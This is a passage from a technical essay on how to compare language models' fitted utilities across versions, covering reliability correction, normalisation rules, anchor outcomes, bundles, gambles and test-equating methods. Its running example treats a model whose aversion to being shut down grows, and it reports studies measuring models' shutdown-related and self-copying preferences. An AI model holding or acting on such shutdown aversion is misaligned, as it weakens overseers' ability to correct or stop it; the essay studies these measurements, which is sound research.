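Fitted utilities contain error. The share of the variation in a list that reflects real differences between outcomes, and would show up again if the researcher repeated the measurement, is the list's reliability. Charles Spearman, a founder of the theory of mental testing, showed in 1904 what unreliability does to a correlation. If the errors in the two lists are independent, they add to the variation in each list but not to what the lists have in common, so

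observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of list 1 × reliability of list 2)

Suppose the true correlation between any two models' utilities is 0.9, whatever the models' size. If the utilities have a reliability of 0.6 for small models and 0.95 for large ones, a researcher will observe a correlation of 0.54 between two small models and 0.86 between two large ones. The typical difference between standardised utilities, √(2(1 − r)), falls from 0.96 to 0.54 standard deviations, although the large models' values are no more alike than the small models' values. Larger models are more decisive, so their reliability could well be higher.

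The same illusion can arise between successive versions of one model. If three versions have reliabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, and each neighbouring pair has a true correlation of 0.9, the observed correlations are 0.62 between the first two versions and 0.78 between the last two. Someone might wrongly conclude that the model's values were becoming more stable.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that random replies alone can't have lowered reliability much in this experiment, except for the weakest models. With 8,965 pairs and 20 replies per pair, each outcome appears in about 36 pairs and receives about 700 replies. For a model whose choices are close to 50–50, that determines each utility to within about 0.07 on a scale where the noise is 1. Reliability would be as low as 0.6 only if the true utilities varied so little that the model's decisiveness was about 5%.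 At a decisiveness of 18%, reliability is about 0.95, and even the fine-tuned Llama model whose decisiveness fell to 41.6% would score about 0.99.

A small model may also make errors that are not random. If it responds to an accident of wording in one outcome, it will do so in all 36 pairs and all 700 replies, and the fit will count that response as part of the outcome's utility. The utilities of two small models with different quirks of this kind would correlate poorly, and repeating the questions would not reveal why. Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording, language and labels of their questions, but they show the resulting correlations only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are among the more capable models in the comparison.

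### An analysis that could settle it

Researchers could separate real convergence from falling noise by measuring each model's reliability and correcting for it. The easiest way to measure reliability needs no new questions. They would divide each model's pairs at random into two halves, fit utilities to each half, and correlate the two sets. Because each half has half the data, the correlation h between them understates the reliability of the full set, and the standard correction is 2h/(1 + h). Halves that correlate at 0.43, for example, imply a reliability of 0.6. Dividing the observed correlation between two models by the square root of the product of their reliabilities then estimates the true correlation. In the example above, this raises both 0.54 and 0.86 to 0.9.

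If the corrected correlations still rise with MMLU score, the convergence is real, but if they are flat, the original trend came from measurement error. The correction is unstable for very unreliable lists and can give correlations above 1, so the researchers should report its uncertainty and leave out models that answer almost at random.

Splitting the pairs can't detect the effects of quirks in wording, because both halves describe the outcomes in the same words. To detect them, the team would have to test the small models as well as the large ones on reworded descriptions, and use the correlation between the utilities from the original and reworded descriptions as the reliability.

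A second test would replace some of the large models' replies with coin flips until those models were as indecisive as the small ones, and then refit the utilities. If the large models still agreed with each other more than the small ones do, random replies would not explain the trend. The researchers could also collect more replies from the small models and see whether the correlations rise. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's fitted means were more sensitive to the number of replies than to temperature, so the effect of adding replies is worth checking even for a capable model.

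### Giving every scale an equal say

Economists and philosophers have argued about standardisation for decades, because people's preferences raise the same problem as models' utilities. Alice's choices can show that she prefers coffee to tea, and Bob's that he prefers beer to vodka, but they can't show that her preference is twice as strong as his. A similar problem arises for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to compare how much is at stake under each.

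*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) compares six ways of making such scales comparable. Each equalises a different quantity, which can be the range, the variance, the distance from the average option to the best one, the distance from the worst to the average, or one of two kinds of average absolute distance. In the running example, 2 new units equal 1 old unit, but equalising the standard deviation gives a figure of 2.9, the range gives 3, the distance from average to best gives 2.4, and the distance from worst to average gives 3.6.

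To choose among the rules, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose a principle of equal say, under which two moral theories that a person finds equally credible should have equal influence on that person's decisions. The range rule badly violates this principle. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose outcomes range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. The range rule makes one lie as bad, on the absolutist theory, as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore must not lie, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were a millionth of one percent. The range rule gives far more influence to a theory that sorts options into two classes than to one that places most options close together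 between rare extremes.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for the variance partly on geometric grounds. They treat each theory's list of values as a point in a space with one axis per option. The lists that value all options equally form a straight line, and a theory on that line has no influence on any decision. Theories therefore have equal say when they are equally far from the line, and that distance is proportional to the standard deviation. The argument relies on ordinary straight-line distance, and they acknowledge that two other standard definitions of distance lead to the range rule and to the mean distance from the median. Their second argument is based on voting power. A tiny increase in a person's confidence in a theory should improve the person's expected decisions by the same amount for every theory, judged by that theory's own standards. They prove that only the variance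 rule meets this condition.

These are good arguments about how to make decisions, but they don't carry over well to measuring change. Two versions of a model aren't making a joint decision, so there is no need to stop one from outweighing the other. Equal say also requires ignoring any general difference in how much is at stake, which a researcher may want to measure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss the objection that some theories have higher stakes than others, and they disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare.

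Their discussion of which options to include is more directly useful. A rule that normalises over only the options in the current decision can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. They therefore prefer to normalise over all the options a person might ever face, weighted by fixed prior probabilities. For language models, the equivalent would be to define a population of outcomes in advance, with weights for each subject, and sample from it for every version. That would stop the result from depending on one researcher's list, but a change in the model's values could still shift the mean and the spread.

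*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with the same three philosophers, notes that a rule for combining utilities must depend on irrelevant alternatives, meaning options other than the ones being compared, if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one utility function dictate the result. The post also concedes that the search for a clearly best rule in a sense failed.

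### The case for the range rule

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends the 0–1 rule without appealing to fairness. He starts from the view that a person's utility is only a position in their ranking of outcomes. Everyone at the bottom of their own ranking then has no preferences satisfied at all. Claiming that one person's bottom is lower than another's brings in some other idea of well-being. He concludes that if the scale has a top and a bottom, setting them to 1 and 0 is the only correct way to compare.

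Hausman still objects to the rule, which implies, for instance, that people who can imagine great bliss are worse off, because their actual lives lie further below the top of their ranking. He concludes that well-being can't consist of satisfied preferences. Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replied that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also reject Hausman's claim that no other rule is possible.

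Even if Hausman is right, his argument is about the best and worst outcomes a person can conceive of, whereas a list of 500 outcomes contains only the best and worst that a researcher thought to include. Those two are also among the hardest to measure, because their fitted utilities depend heavily on the regularisation. The rule is safer where the extremes are known. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which scores models by how serious their mistakes are, sets 0 and 1 at the theoretical worst and best scores on the same set of questions, so the endpoints don't depend on any model's answers.

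At least for a model that ranks gambles by their average utility, N's values of 0.25 and 0.5 on the 0–1 scale are the two versions' break-even chances in the earlier gamble between a saved life and shutdown. The rise therefore describes a real difference between the versions, but it depends on N, L and S together, so it doesn't show which of the three changed.

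## Fixing the zero and the unit with one or two anchor outcomes

Standardising goes wrong because every outcome helps to set the scale, including those whose utility changed. A researcher can instead pick one or two anchor outcomes in advance, assume that their utility stayed the same, and measure the others relative to them. One anchor fixes the zero, and a second fixes the unit.

### "No change" as the zero

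An outcome in which nothing happens is a natural zero. In the running example, the researcher would subtract N's utility from every utility in the same version. The old version's numbers don't change, because N was already at 0. The new version's numbers become 0, 2, 4 and 6 for N, M, K and L, and −6 for S. This removes the arbitrary half-unit shift, but each version's utilities are still measured in units of its own noise. M, K and L therefore still seem to have doubled, and S seems to have fallen by 5 instead of 2.

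Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, used this anchor to compare models with themselves in different settings. They told a model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, or gave it no setting, and then made it choose between two outcomes. Each setting is fitted separately and has its own arbitrary zero, so comparing settings raises the same problem as comparing versions.

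The team chose 50 outcomes of the kinds Mazeika and colleagues had used, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money won or owed, and nuclear war. They tested five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and let each reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. The list was short enough to ask about all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order, which made 24,500 choices per model and 122,500 in total.

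The team set the utility of one outcome, "No change from the current state occurs", to 0 in every setting. They decided against standardising because each setting's zero would then be its own mean, "a moving baseline". In the running example, the same problem made N appear to rise when only S had changed.

Trhlik and colleagues write that choices determine utilities up to an added constant. But they also fitted a separate spread for each outcome, and with free spreads the unit is undetermined too. Their description of the fit doesn't include a rule for setting the unit. This doesn't affect their main result about distances, which uses ratios of utilities, because a change of unit multiplies both utilities in a ratio by the same number. It would affect the difference between an outcome's utilities in two settings.

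For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other, ignoring minus signs, in each of the five settings. They call this ratio an exchange rate, although Mazeika and colleagues computed theirs differently, from curves fitted to different amounts of a good. Trhlik and colleagues then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. A result of 1 would mean that the setting made no difference to the ratio.

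| Model | Median pair | 75th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.69 | 5.40 | 29.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.15 | 3.09 | 10.06 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.33 | 4.07 | 45.70 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 | 10.90 | 155.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 | 7.74 | 75.76 |

The five medians average 2.47, so a model that values one outcome at twice another in one setting might value it at five times the other in a different setting. But this average comes from comparing the two most extreme of five settings, and the typical shift between two settings was a factor of 1.55. Some of the 2.47 is also sampling error, since even five repeats of a single setting would give a result above 1. Reasoning seems to enlarge the shifts. When Qwen3-30B had to answer without reasoning, its median fell to 1.36.

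### Ratios depend on where the zero lies

A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. *Better than nothing on defining the valence of a life*, a philosophical paper about what makes a life good or bad overall, uses the Celsius scale to make this point. Ratios require a defined zero, but defining one isn't enough to make them meaningful. Setting the utility of "no change" to 0 is similar to setting the freezing point of water to 0 °C, so it doesn't by itself make ratios of utilities meaningful.

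With "no change" at 0, an outcome's utility is its distance from "no change". The ratio of two outcomes' utilities therefore depends on "no change" as well as on the two outcomes. Suppose that in some setting the model comes to dislike the status quo, so that "no change" falls by one old unit and nothing else moves. Because the researcher holds "no change" at 0, the other outcomes all seem to rise by 1. The life goes from 3 to 4 and the books from 1 to 2, so the life now seems worth twice as much as the books instead of three times. Shutdown goes from −1 to 0, so the ratio of the life to shutdown becomes undefined. Yet the model's choices among the life, the books and shutdown haven't changed.

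Something like this may have happened in the experiment. Trhlik and colleagues note that Mistral Small 4 strongly disfavoured the status quo in the Reddit setting, and Mistral also has the most extreme ratios in the table. An outcome close to "no change" would tend to produce very large shifts, because the ratio then has a tiny denominator. When the team divided by the utility of receiving $1 million or $100 million, which most models presumably place well above the status quo, the average shifts were smaller, at 1.92 and 2.09. Ignoring minus signs causes a different error, because an outcome that goes from slightly good to equally bad then counts as unchanged.

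The paper's best evidence that settings alter a model's preferences doesn't depend on an anchor, because changing the zero cannot reverse a ranking. In the school-essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video-blog setting and for none in the other three settings. Most of the ranking was stable, however, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. The ratios would be more convincing if they shifted by similar amounts when several different outcomes were used as the zero.

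Researchers who use life-satisfaction surveys to value longer lives also need a neutral point, the score at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) collects estimates from studies that used different questions to measure it. Ten extra years at a satisfaction of 5 on a 10-point scale are worth 30 points if the neutral point is 2 and 50 points if it is 0.

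### Opting out as the zero

When the options are tasks instead of states of the world, declining the task can serve as the zero. Anthropic did this in its 2025 system card for Claude 4. It included an opt-out among the tasks Claude chose between and set the opt-out's score to 0. A positive score means Claude would rather do the task than skip it.

A task's distance from opting out is easier to interpret than its distance from "no change", but the value of opting out depends heavily on training, because developers adjust how readily each version refuses requests. If a new version is more reluctant to refuse, it values opting out less, and every task appears to gain utility.

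An experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 also set the opt-out to 0, but the same zero didn't work for both single tasks and sequences of tasks. Haiku rated opting out below many single tasks but above sequences of them. If each task is better than nothing and their utilities add up, doing several should be better still. Haiku may value each additional task less, or it may treat opting out of one task and opting out of several as different outcomes.

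### Finding the zero from bundles

Bundles can locate the zero without the assumption that a particular outcome kept its utility. A bundle joins two outcomes with "and", such as "a school gets books and a house is saved from fire". Suppose the model's true utilities u add up, so that u(A and B) = u(A) + u(B). The fit returns v = au + b, where a depends on the noise and b is arbitrary. Then

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) = [au(A) + au(B) + b] − [au(A) + b] − [au(B) + b] = −b

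An outcome with a true utility of 0 has a fitted utility of b, so subtracting b from every fitted utility corrects the zero point.

In the new version of the running example, the books are at 2.5, the house is at 4.5, and the bundle of both would be at 6.5. Since 6.5 − 2.5 − 4.5 = −0.5, b is 0.5. "Nothing changes" is also at 0.5, as it should be if it is worth nothing to the model. If the two estimates of b differed, the researcher would have a reason to doubt one of them.

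Choices between bundles of outcomes can also show which of several explanations is right when choices between single outcomes can't. The new version's fitted numbers were equally consistent with three explanations. The first is that only S fell and the noise halved. The second is that each of the other four outcomes rose by two units and the noise halved. The third is that M, K and L doubled, S fell steeply, and the noise stayed the same.

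If only S fell, the bundle is worth as much as the saved life, and the new version picks each half the time. If the other four outcomes rose, the books are worth 3 old units, the house 4 and the life 5, so the bundle is worth 7 and the new version picks it over the life 99.8% of the time. If M, K and L doubled, the bundle is again worth as much as the life, because doubling the values also doubles their sum. Bundles can therefore fix the zero but not the unit.

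This method assumes that utilities add up, which they often won't. Suppose the new version values the two good things together at 2.7 old units instead of 3. The bundle's fitted utility is then 5.9, and the estimate of b becomes 1.1 instead of 0.5. The books now appear to lie 1.4 above the zero instead of 2, and an outcome with a fitted utility of 0.8 appears to be bad although it is good. If only the newer version has diminishing returns, its estimated zero is too high, and every outcome seems to have got worse.

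*The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel, 2023) examines what must hold before it makes sense to add up well-being across people. There has to be a natural way to combine the things measured that behaves like addition, as laying rods end to end does for length. One candidate Nebel explores is joining propositions with "and", which is also how a bundle prompt combines outcomes. Forced choices can test part of the requirement. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer "A and C" to "B and C", whatever C is.

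Larger bundles provide another test of additivity. By the same algebra, the fitted utilities of k outcomes should add up to (k − 1)b more than the fitted utility of their bundle. The excess should be b for two outcomes, 2b for three and 3b for four. If it grows faster or slower, the utilities aren't additive and the estimated zero isn't reliable. Haiku's ratings of task sequences suggest that some models would fail this test.

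### The zero point in research on AI wellbeing

The zero matters most when a researcher wants to call something good or bad for a model, not just better or worse than something else. Ren and colleagues, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), study "functional wellbeing", meaning behaviour that resembles pleasure and pain whether or not the model feels anything. Williams (2026) describes their method in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical review of this and similar research. The team placed transcripts of two conversations in a model's context as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers and repeated the procedure with 56 language models.

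The team reports a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* website lists average scores for types of conversation, from +2.30 for positive personal reflection down to −1.63 for attempts to make the model break its rules, but doesn't explain how the team located the zero. Williams mentions a technique for finding an absolute zero and separately reports that the team compared bundles of experiences. The results suggested that the models' preferences have meaningful distances as well as an order. By the algebra above, such comparisons could also yield a zero if a bundle's utility is the sum of the utilities of its experiences.

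Several types of conversation score close to zero. Legal and compliance tasks score +0.13, nonsensical input −0.04 and writing bad news −0.12. Raising the zero by 0.15 would count legal work as a bad experience, and lowering it by the same amount would count nonsensical input and writing bad news as good ones.

To compare models, the Center for AI Safety computes the share of each model's conversations that are not "confidently negative." Because this measure counts conversations, it avoids comparing units directly. The Center's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that, among the leading models, Grok 4.20 scored highest and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest. Larger models were consistently less happy than smaller ones from the same family.

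Counting only "confidently" negative conversations may make the measure depend on choice noise again. Suppose a conversation counts as confidently negative when the model's noise would put it above zero on fewer than 5% of occasions. Take two models whose true utilities are identical and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first model's noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 98% of its conversations are not confidently negative. If the second model's noise is half as large, its share is 91%. The second model seems less happy only because it answers more consistently. If every conversation below zero counted as negative, the share of non-negative conversations would be 69% for both models. Larger models tend to be more decisive, so this could explain part of the pattern within families. The Center could check by also publishing the share of conversations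 with utility below zero.

Williams doubts that the scale measures anything like pleasure, and argues that the answers could equally reflect preferences, judgements about what is valuable, or role-play. Models given a tool for ending conversations used it more in those with lower utility, but the link was much stronger in some models than in others. The team didn't test whether models try to prolong the conversations they rate highly. A model that has learned which requests are inappropriate might end those conversations and also call them sad, without any state resembling displeasure.

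These objections don't rule out a meaningful zero for preferences, but the evidence for one could be stronger. Williams reports that models' self-ratings of single conversations correlated with the utilities at 0.47 on average. Like the earlier robustness checks, this correlation is no evidence about the zero. However, the self-rating scale, which runs from 1 to 7, has its own neutral point at 4, "neither happy nor unhappy". If conversations with a utility of 0 also receive a rating of about 4, the zero is more credible. More generally, *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) recommends that, before attributing a welfare state to a model, researchers check whether several measures converge and whether the supposed state also predicts behaviour in other settings.

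### Two anchors fix the unit as well

With a second anchor, the researcher can remove the noise as well as the arbitrary zero. If N and L are the anchors, the rescaled utility of an outcome is

u′ = (u − uN) / (uL − uN)

Rescaling each fitted utility u(x) to (u(x) − u(N)) / (u(L) − u(N)) sets "nothing changes" (N) to 0 and "a life is saved" (L) to 1 in both versions. Adding a constant to every fitted utility doesn't affect the result, because the constant cancels in both differences. Multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't either, because the number cancels between the numerator and denominator. A rescaled utility of 0.33 means the outcome is a third of the way from "nothing changes" to "a life is saved".

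The table shows the running example with one anchor, then with two different pairs of anchors. Each cell gives the old version's utility, then the new version's.

| Outcome | N = 0 only | N = 0 and L = 1 | S = 0 and N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: nothing changes | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| M: a school gets books | 1 → 2 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 2 → 1.33 |
| K: a house is saved from fire | 2 → 4 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 3 → 1.67 |
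| L: a life is saved | 3 → 6 | 1 → 1 | 4 → 2 |
| S: the model is shut down | −1 → −6 | −0.33 → −1 | 0 → 0 |

With N and L as anchors, S falls from −0.33 to −1 and no other outcome's value changes, which is correct. The fall is two-thirds of a life, or two units on the old scale, where a life was worth three.

With S and N as anchors, the unit is the distance from shutdown to "nothing changes", and that distance really tripled between the versions. The books, the house and the life therefore seem to lose 33%, 44% and 50% of their utility, while shutdown seems unchanged. Someone who trusted these anchors would report that the new version cares half as much about human life. The formula works in both cases, so the calculation doesn't reveal the error.

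Hausman's 0–1 rule also fixes two points on the scale, but it selects them by rank. The best or worst outcome can differ between versions, but the rule gives every version's best outcome the same utility, and likewise every version's worst. Naming the anchors in advance at least lets others see and dispute the assumption that each anchor has the same utility in every version.

Epoch AI, a research group, uses a similar method in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which sets the scale's zero and unit. A released model's weights don't change, so Epoch can rely on its anchors' ability staying the same. But someone comparing utilities across model versions has to assume that each anchor outcome has the same utility for both versions.

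The anchors should be well apart on the scale. If each anchor's fitted utility is uncertain by about 0.1, the unit is uncertain by about 5% when the anchors are 3 units apart and by about 14% when they are 1 unit apart. But if they are too far apart, the model always picks the same one, and regularisation determines much of the gap between them. Suppose the anchors are the books and the life, with 20 replies per pair and half an imaginary win added to each side. If the researcher measures each gap only from its direct comparison, the house moves from about 0.5 to about 0.65 on the new scale, although none of the three outcomes changed. This again happens because smoothing shrinks long gaps more than short ones. Adding up the gaps between neighbouring outcomes avoids most of the error.

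### Letting the model choose a gamble

Economists have another way to place outcomes between two anchors, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. The researcher picks a good outcome and a bad one as endpoints, and then offers the model a choice between X for certain and a gamble that gives the good outcome with probability p and the bad one otherwise. If p is close to 1, the model should take the gamble, and if it is close to 0, it should take X. The researcher varies p until the model picks each option half the time. If the model ranks gambles by their average utility, then at that point

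u(X) = p × u(good) + (1 − p) × u(bad)

and, after rearranging,

p = (u(X) − u(bad)) / (u(good) − u(bad))

This is the two-anchor formula again, so p is the utility of X on a scale from 0 for the bad endpoint to 1 for the good one. The researcher reads p directly from the model's choices, without fitted distances.

Choice noise doesn't change the value of p at which a version is indifferent. Suppose each version chooses between saving a house for certain and a gamble that saves a life with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. At p = 0.5, the old version picks the house 64% of the time and the new version 76%. At p = 0.8, they pick it 39% and 29% of the time. Both versions are indifferent at p = 0.67, although the new version's choices change more sharply with p. A version that answers some questions at random also crosses 50% at the same p, because random replies split evenly. Noise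 does make the estimate of p less precise. Twenty replies near the point of indifference estimate p to within about 0.13 for the old version and 0.07 for the new one.

Shutdown (S) is worse than "nothing changes" (N), so it has to be one of the gamble's endpoints. The researcher offers the model a choice between N for certain and a gamble between a saved life (L) and S. With N at 0 and L at 1, S has a utility of −p/(1 − p) if the model is indifferent when the probability of L is p. The old version is indifferent at p = 0.25 and the new version at p = 0.5, so S is at −0.33 for the old version and −1 for the new one. The two-anchor formula gives the same values.

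The method still needs endpoints whose utility did not change. If the researcher had measured N between S and L and assumed both were stable, N would have seemed to rise from 0.25 to 0.5. Extreme endpoints, such as human extinction and a cure for all diseases, would also put most ordinary outcomes so close together on the scale that the researcher could separate them only by tiny differences in p, which a language model may not treat consistently.

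A more serious worry is that models, like people, may not rank gambles by average utility. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that people weigh an 86% chance of a gain as if it were about 67%. If the old version weighed probabilities this way, it would be indifferent between the house and the gamble at p = 0.86 instead of 0.67. If the new version weighed them correctly, the house's measured utility would drop from 0.86 to 0.67 even though its real utility hadn't changed. This error is likely, because Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models follow average utility more closely, so a newer version will often differ from an older one in this way. A model might also avoid gambles for reasons unrelated to the outcomes, for example because training has made it reluctant to gamble with someone's life.

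A researcher can look for such errors by measuring the same outcome with two different gambles. To measure S again, the researcher could use the saved house instead of the saved life as the good endpoint. A model that ranks gambles by average utility would be indifferent to the gamble at p = 0.33 in the old version and 0.6 in the new one. Multiplying −p/(1 − p) by the house's utility of 0.67 again gives S utilities of −0.33 and −1. If the two gambles give clearly different utilities for S in the same version, that version doesn't rank gambles by average utility, and its values of p aren't utilities.

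Gambles also check the fitted distances, whereas the earlier tests on held-out pairs mostly showed that the fitted utilities rank outcomes correctly. If the fit puts the house two-thirds of the way from "nothing changes" to a saved life, the model should be indifferent between the house and a gamble with a 0.67 chance of a saved life and a 0.33 chance that nothing changes. If it is, the two methods support each other, because the fit infers distances from noise in the model's choices and the gamble doesn't.

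## Linking many anchors with methods from test equating

With only two anchors, an error in either one distorts the scale, and the researcher can't detect it from the calculation. Using more anchors averages out some of the errors and can show where the anchors are inconsistent. But the researcher then needs a rule for combining them, because no single zero and unit will line up ten or fifty anchors perfectly.

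Testing organisations have worked on this problem for decades. The College Board used to introduce a new form of the SAT, an American university entrance test, at every national test date so that nobody could learn the questions in advance. No two forms are equally hard, and the people taking one may be more able than those taking the next. Test equating is a set of methods for making scores from different forms comparable. No published study appears to have applied the full methods to language models' utilities across versions, so this section's calculations on the running example and its changes to the methods are new.

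### Item response theory

Most modern equating uses item response theory (IRT), a family of models that predict whether a person will answer a question correctly. A common version is

P(correct) = Φ( a(θ − b) )

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The number a is the question's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises as ability passes b. Many testing programmes replace Φ with the logistic curve. The simplest variant, the Rasch model, gives every question the same discrimination, and a more complex one adds a chance of guessing correctly.

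Like Thurstonian fits, IRT scales have no natural zero or unit, and the algebraic reason is the same. In *An NCME Instructional Module on IRT Equating Methods*, Cook and Eignor show that replacing θ by Aθ + B, b by Ab + B and a by a/A leaves a(θ − b) unchanged, so every predicted answer stays the same. LOGIST, their example program, fixes the scale by setting the mean ability of each group it analyses to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. If a strong group and a weak group answer the same questions and are analysed separately, each question therefore gets two different difficulties.

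Testing bodies use an anchor design, in which two groups take different forms that share some questions. Because the shared questions are identical, any systematic difference between their two sets of difficulties must come from the scales. In Cook and Eignor's example, two analyses share 20 questions, whose difficulties have a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.06 in the first analysis, and 0.43 and 0.97 in the second. Multiplying the second set by 1.06/0.97 = 1.09 and adding 0.29 gives both sets the same mean and standard deviation. The same calculation then converts every other difficulty in the second analysis to the scale of the first.

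Cook and Eignor recommend that the anchors make up at least 20% of the test and resemble the rest of it in content and difficulty. For a list of 500 outcomes, that would mean at least 100 anchors.

### Outcomes as questions

In a Thurstonian model, an outcome with mean μ and spread σ has utility below a fixed level t with probability Φ((t − μ)/σ). This is the IRT formula with t in place of ability, μ in place of difficulty and 1/σ in place of discrimination.

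| Testing | Comparing versions of a language model |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of a question, b | Mean utility of an outcome, μ |
| Discrimination of a question, a | 1/σ, which is high for an outcome with little noise |
| One analysis of one group's answers (a calibration run) | One fit to one version's choices |
| Anchor question | Anchor outcome |
| Ability of a person, θ | No real counterpart, only a level t on the utility scale |

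The analogy with test equating fails because the two have different aims. A testing body studies people and treats the questions as fixed, so if an old question has become easier, perhaps because its answer leaked, the staff stop using it as an anchor. When a researcher compares two model versions, the outcomes take the place of the questions, and the researcher is looking for changes in their utilities. A testing body can reasonably assume that most of its questions are stable, but the researcher has to argue for the stability of each anchor outcome, using a method built for cases where stability is normal.

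Discrimination, or how well a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, causes a less obvious problem. Test equating treats it as a property of the question, so it should be the same for both groups once their scores are on the same scale. But σ includes the version's choice noise, which can fall by half from one version to the next. Equating methods that use discriminations to find the unit can therefore give wrong results, a problem testing bodies rarely have.

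### Matching means and spreads

The method in Cook and Eignor's example is called mean/sigma. To put the new version's utilities on the old version's scale, the researcher computes

A = sd(old anchors) / sd(new anchors)

B = mean(old anchors) − A × mean(new anchors)

and replaces every new utility u by Au + B and every new spread σ by Aσ.

In the running example, suppose the anchors are "nothing changes" (N), the schoolbooks (M), the saved house (K) and the saved life (L). Their old utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.118. Their new utilities of 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5 have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 2.236. So A is 0.5 and B is 1.5 − 0.5 × 3.5 = −0.25. The four anchors return to 0, 1, 2 and 3, and shutdown (S) goes from −5.5 to −3, its true value in old units. The new spreads shrink from 1 to 0.5, which is correct because the noise halved.

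Unlike standardising, mean/sigma linking lets the analyst choose the anchors. With only N and L as anchors, it gives the two-anchor formula from earlier. With all five outcomes as anchors, it is equivalent to standardising and produces the same false rise in N.

Mean/sigma is sensitive to a single bad anchor, because a standard deviation gives extra weight to the most distant points. If the fit for the new version puts L at 7.5 instead of 6.5, A falls to 0.43 and the estimate of S becomes −2.5. This one-unit error in one anchor hides a quarter of the real change. Such errors are likely, because regularisation affects the most distant outcomes most.

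A regression line through the anchors that predicts the old utilities from the new ones has a slope equal to the mean/sigma value of A multiplied by the correlation between the two sets. Measurement error lowers that correlation, so it shrinks the new version's utilities when they are converted to the old scale. With a correlation of 0.95, the slope would be 0.475 instead of 0.5. Regressing in the other direction would give 1.9 instead of 2, so converting utilities to the old scale and back would shorten every distance between them by about 10%. Johanson (1987), in *A study of item response theory equating with an anchor test design*, notes that regression fails the requirement of symmetry, under which a link must be the same whichever test serves as the base.

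The mean/mean method takes the unit from the discriminations instead of the difficulties:

A = mean(1/σ of new anchors) / mean(1/σ of old anchors)

with B as before. In the running example, the fits set all the spreads to 1, so A is 1 and B is −2. N, M, K and L go to −1.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5, and S goes to −7.5. The link has removed the difference in zero and left the difference in unit untouched. The same happens if the spreads are free. Mean/mean always returns the correct A multiplied by the ratio of the old noise to the new noise, which here is 0.5 × 2.

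Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, also describe a method that averages the ratios of the discriminations geometrically, and it has the same flaw for this purpose. (Their formula for mean/sigma has the ratio of standard deviations upside down, although their formula for B agrees with the one above.)

### Matching curves

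The other way to link two separate analyses is to compare whole curves. In testing, each anchor question has a curve showing the chance of a correct answer at every level of ability. The researcher chooses the A and B that bring the curves from the two analyses as close together as possible.

Matching choice percentages, the obvious equivalent for language models, cannot determine A and B, because moving a version's zero or changing its unit leaves all its choice percentages the same. The old version picks L over K 76% of the time and the new version does so 92% of the time, and no choice of A and B changes either figure. Matching works in testing because the researcher fixes a level of ability on the old scale and moves only the questions.

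Outcomes therefore need something fixed to be compared with. The following adaptation supplies it, but it is not a published method. Imagine an option whose utility is always t on the old scale, with no noise of its own. An anchor beats this option with probability

old version: P(t) = Φ( (μ − t) / σ )

new version, after linking: P′(t) = Φ( (Aμ′ + B − t) / (Aσ′) )

where μ′ and σ′ are the anchor's mean and spread in the new version's fit. Here A and B do change the percentages, because they move the anchor and not t. The model never has to choose such an option, since the researcher computes the curves from the fitted means and spreads. Each curve is the IRT curve upside down, because it gives the chance of lying above t instead of below it.

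The two standard curve methods differ in what they compare. Haebara's method, from 1980, compares the curves anchor by anchor and minimises

Σ ∫ [P(t) − P′(t)]² w(t) dt

where the sum runs over the anchors and w(t) gives more weight to some levels of t than to others. Stocking and Lord's method, from 1983, adds up the curves first and minimises

∫ [ΣP(t) − ΣP′(t)]² w(t) dt

In testing, the summed curve gives the expected number of anchor questions that a person of a given ability will get right. For outcomes, it gives the expected number of anchors that will beat an option at t. Because Stocking and Lord compare only the totals, a rise in one anchor can cancel a similar fall in another.

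The table applies each method to the running example, with N, M, K and L as anchors and equal weight on every t.

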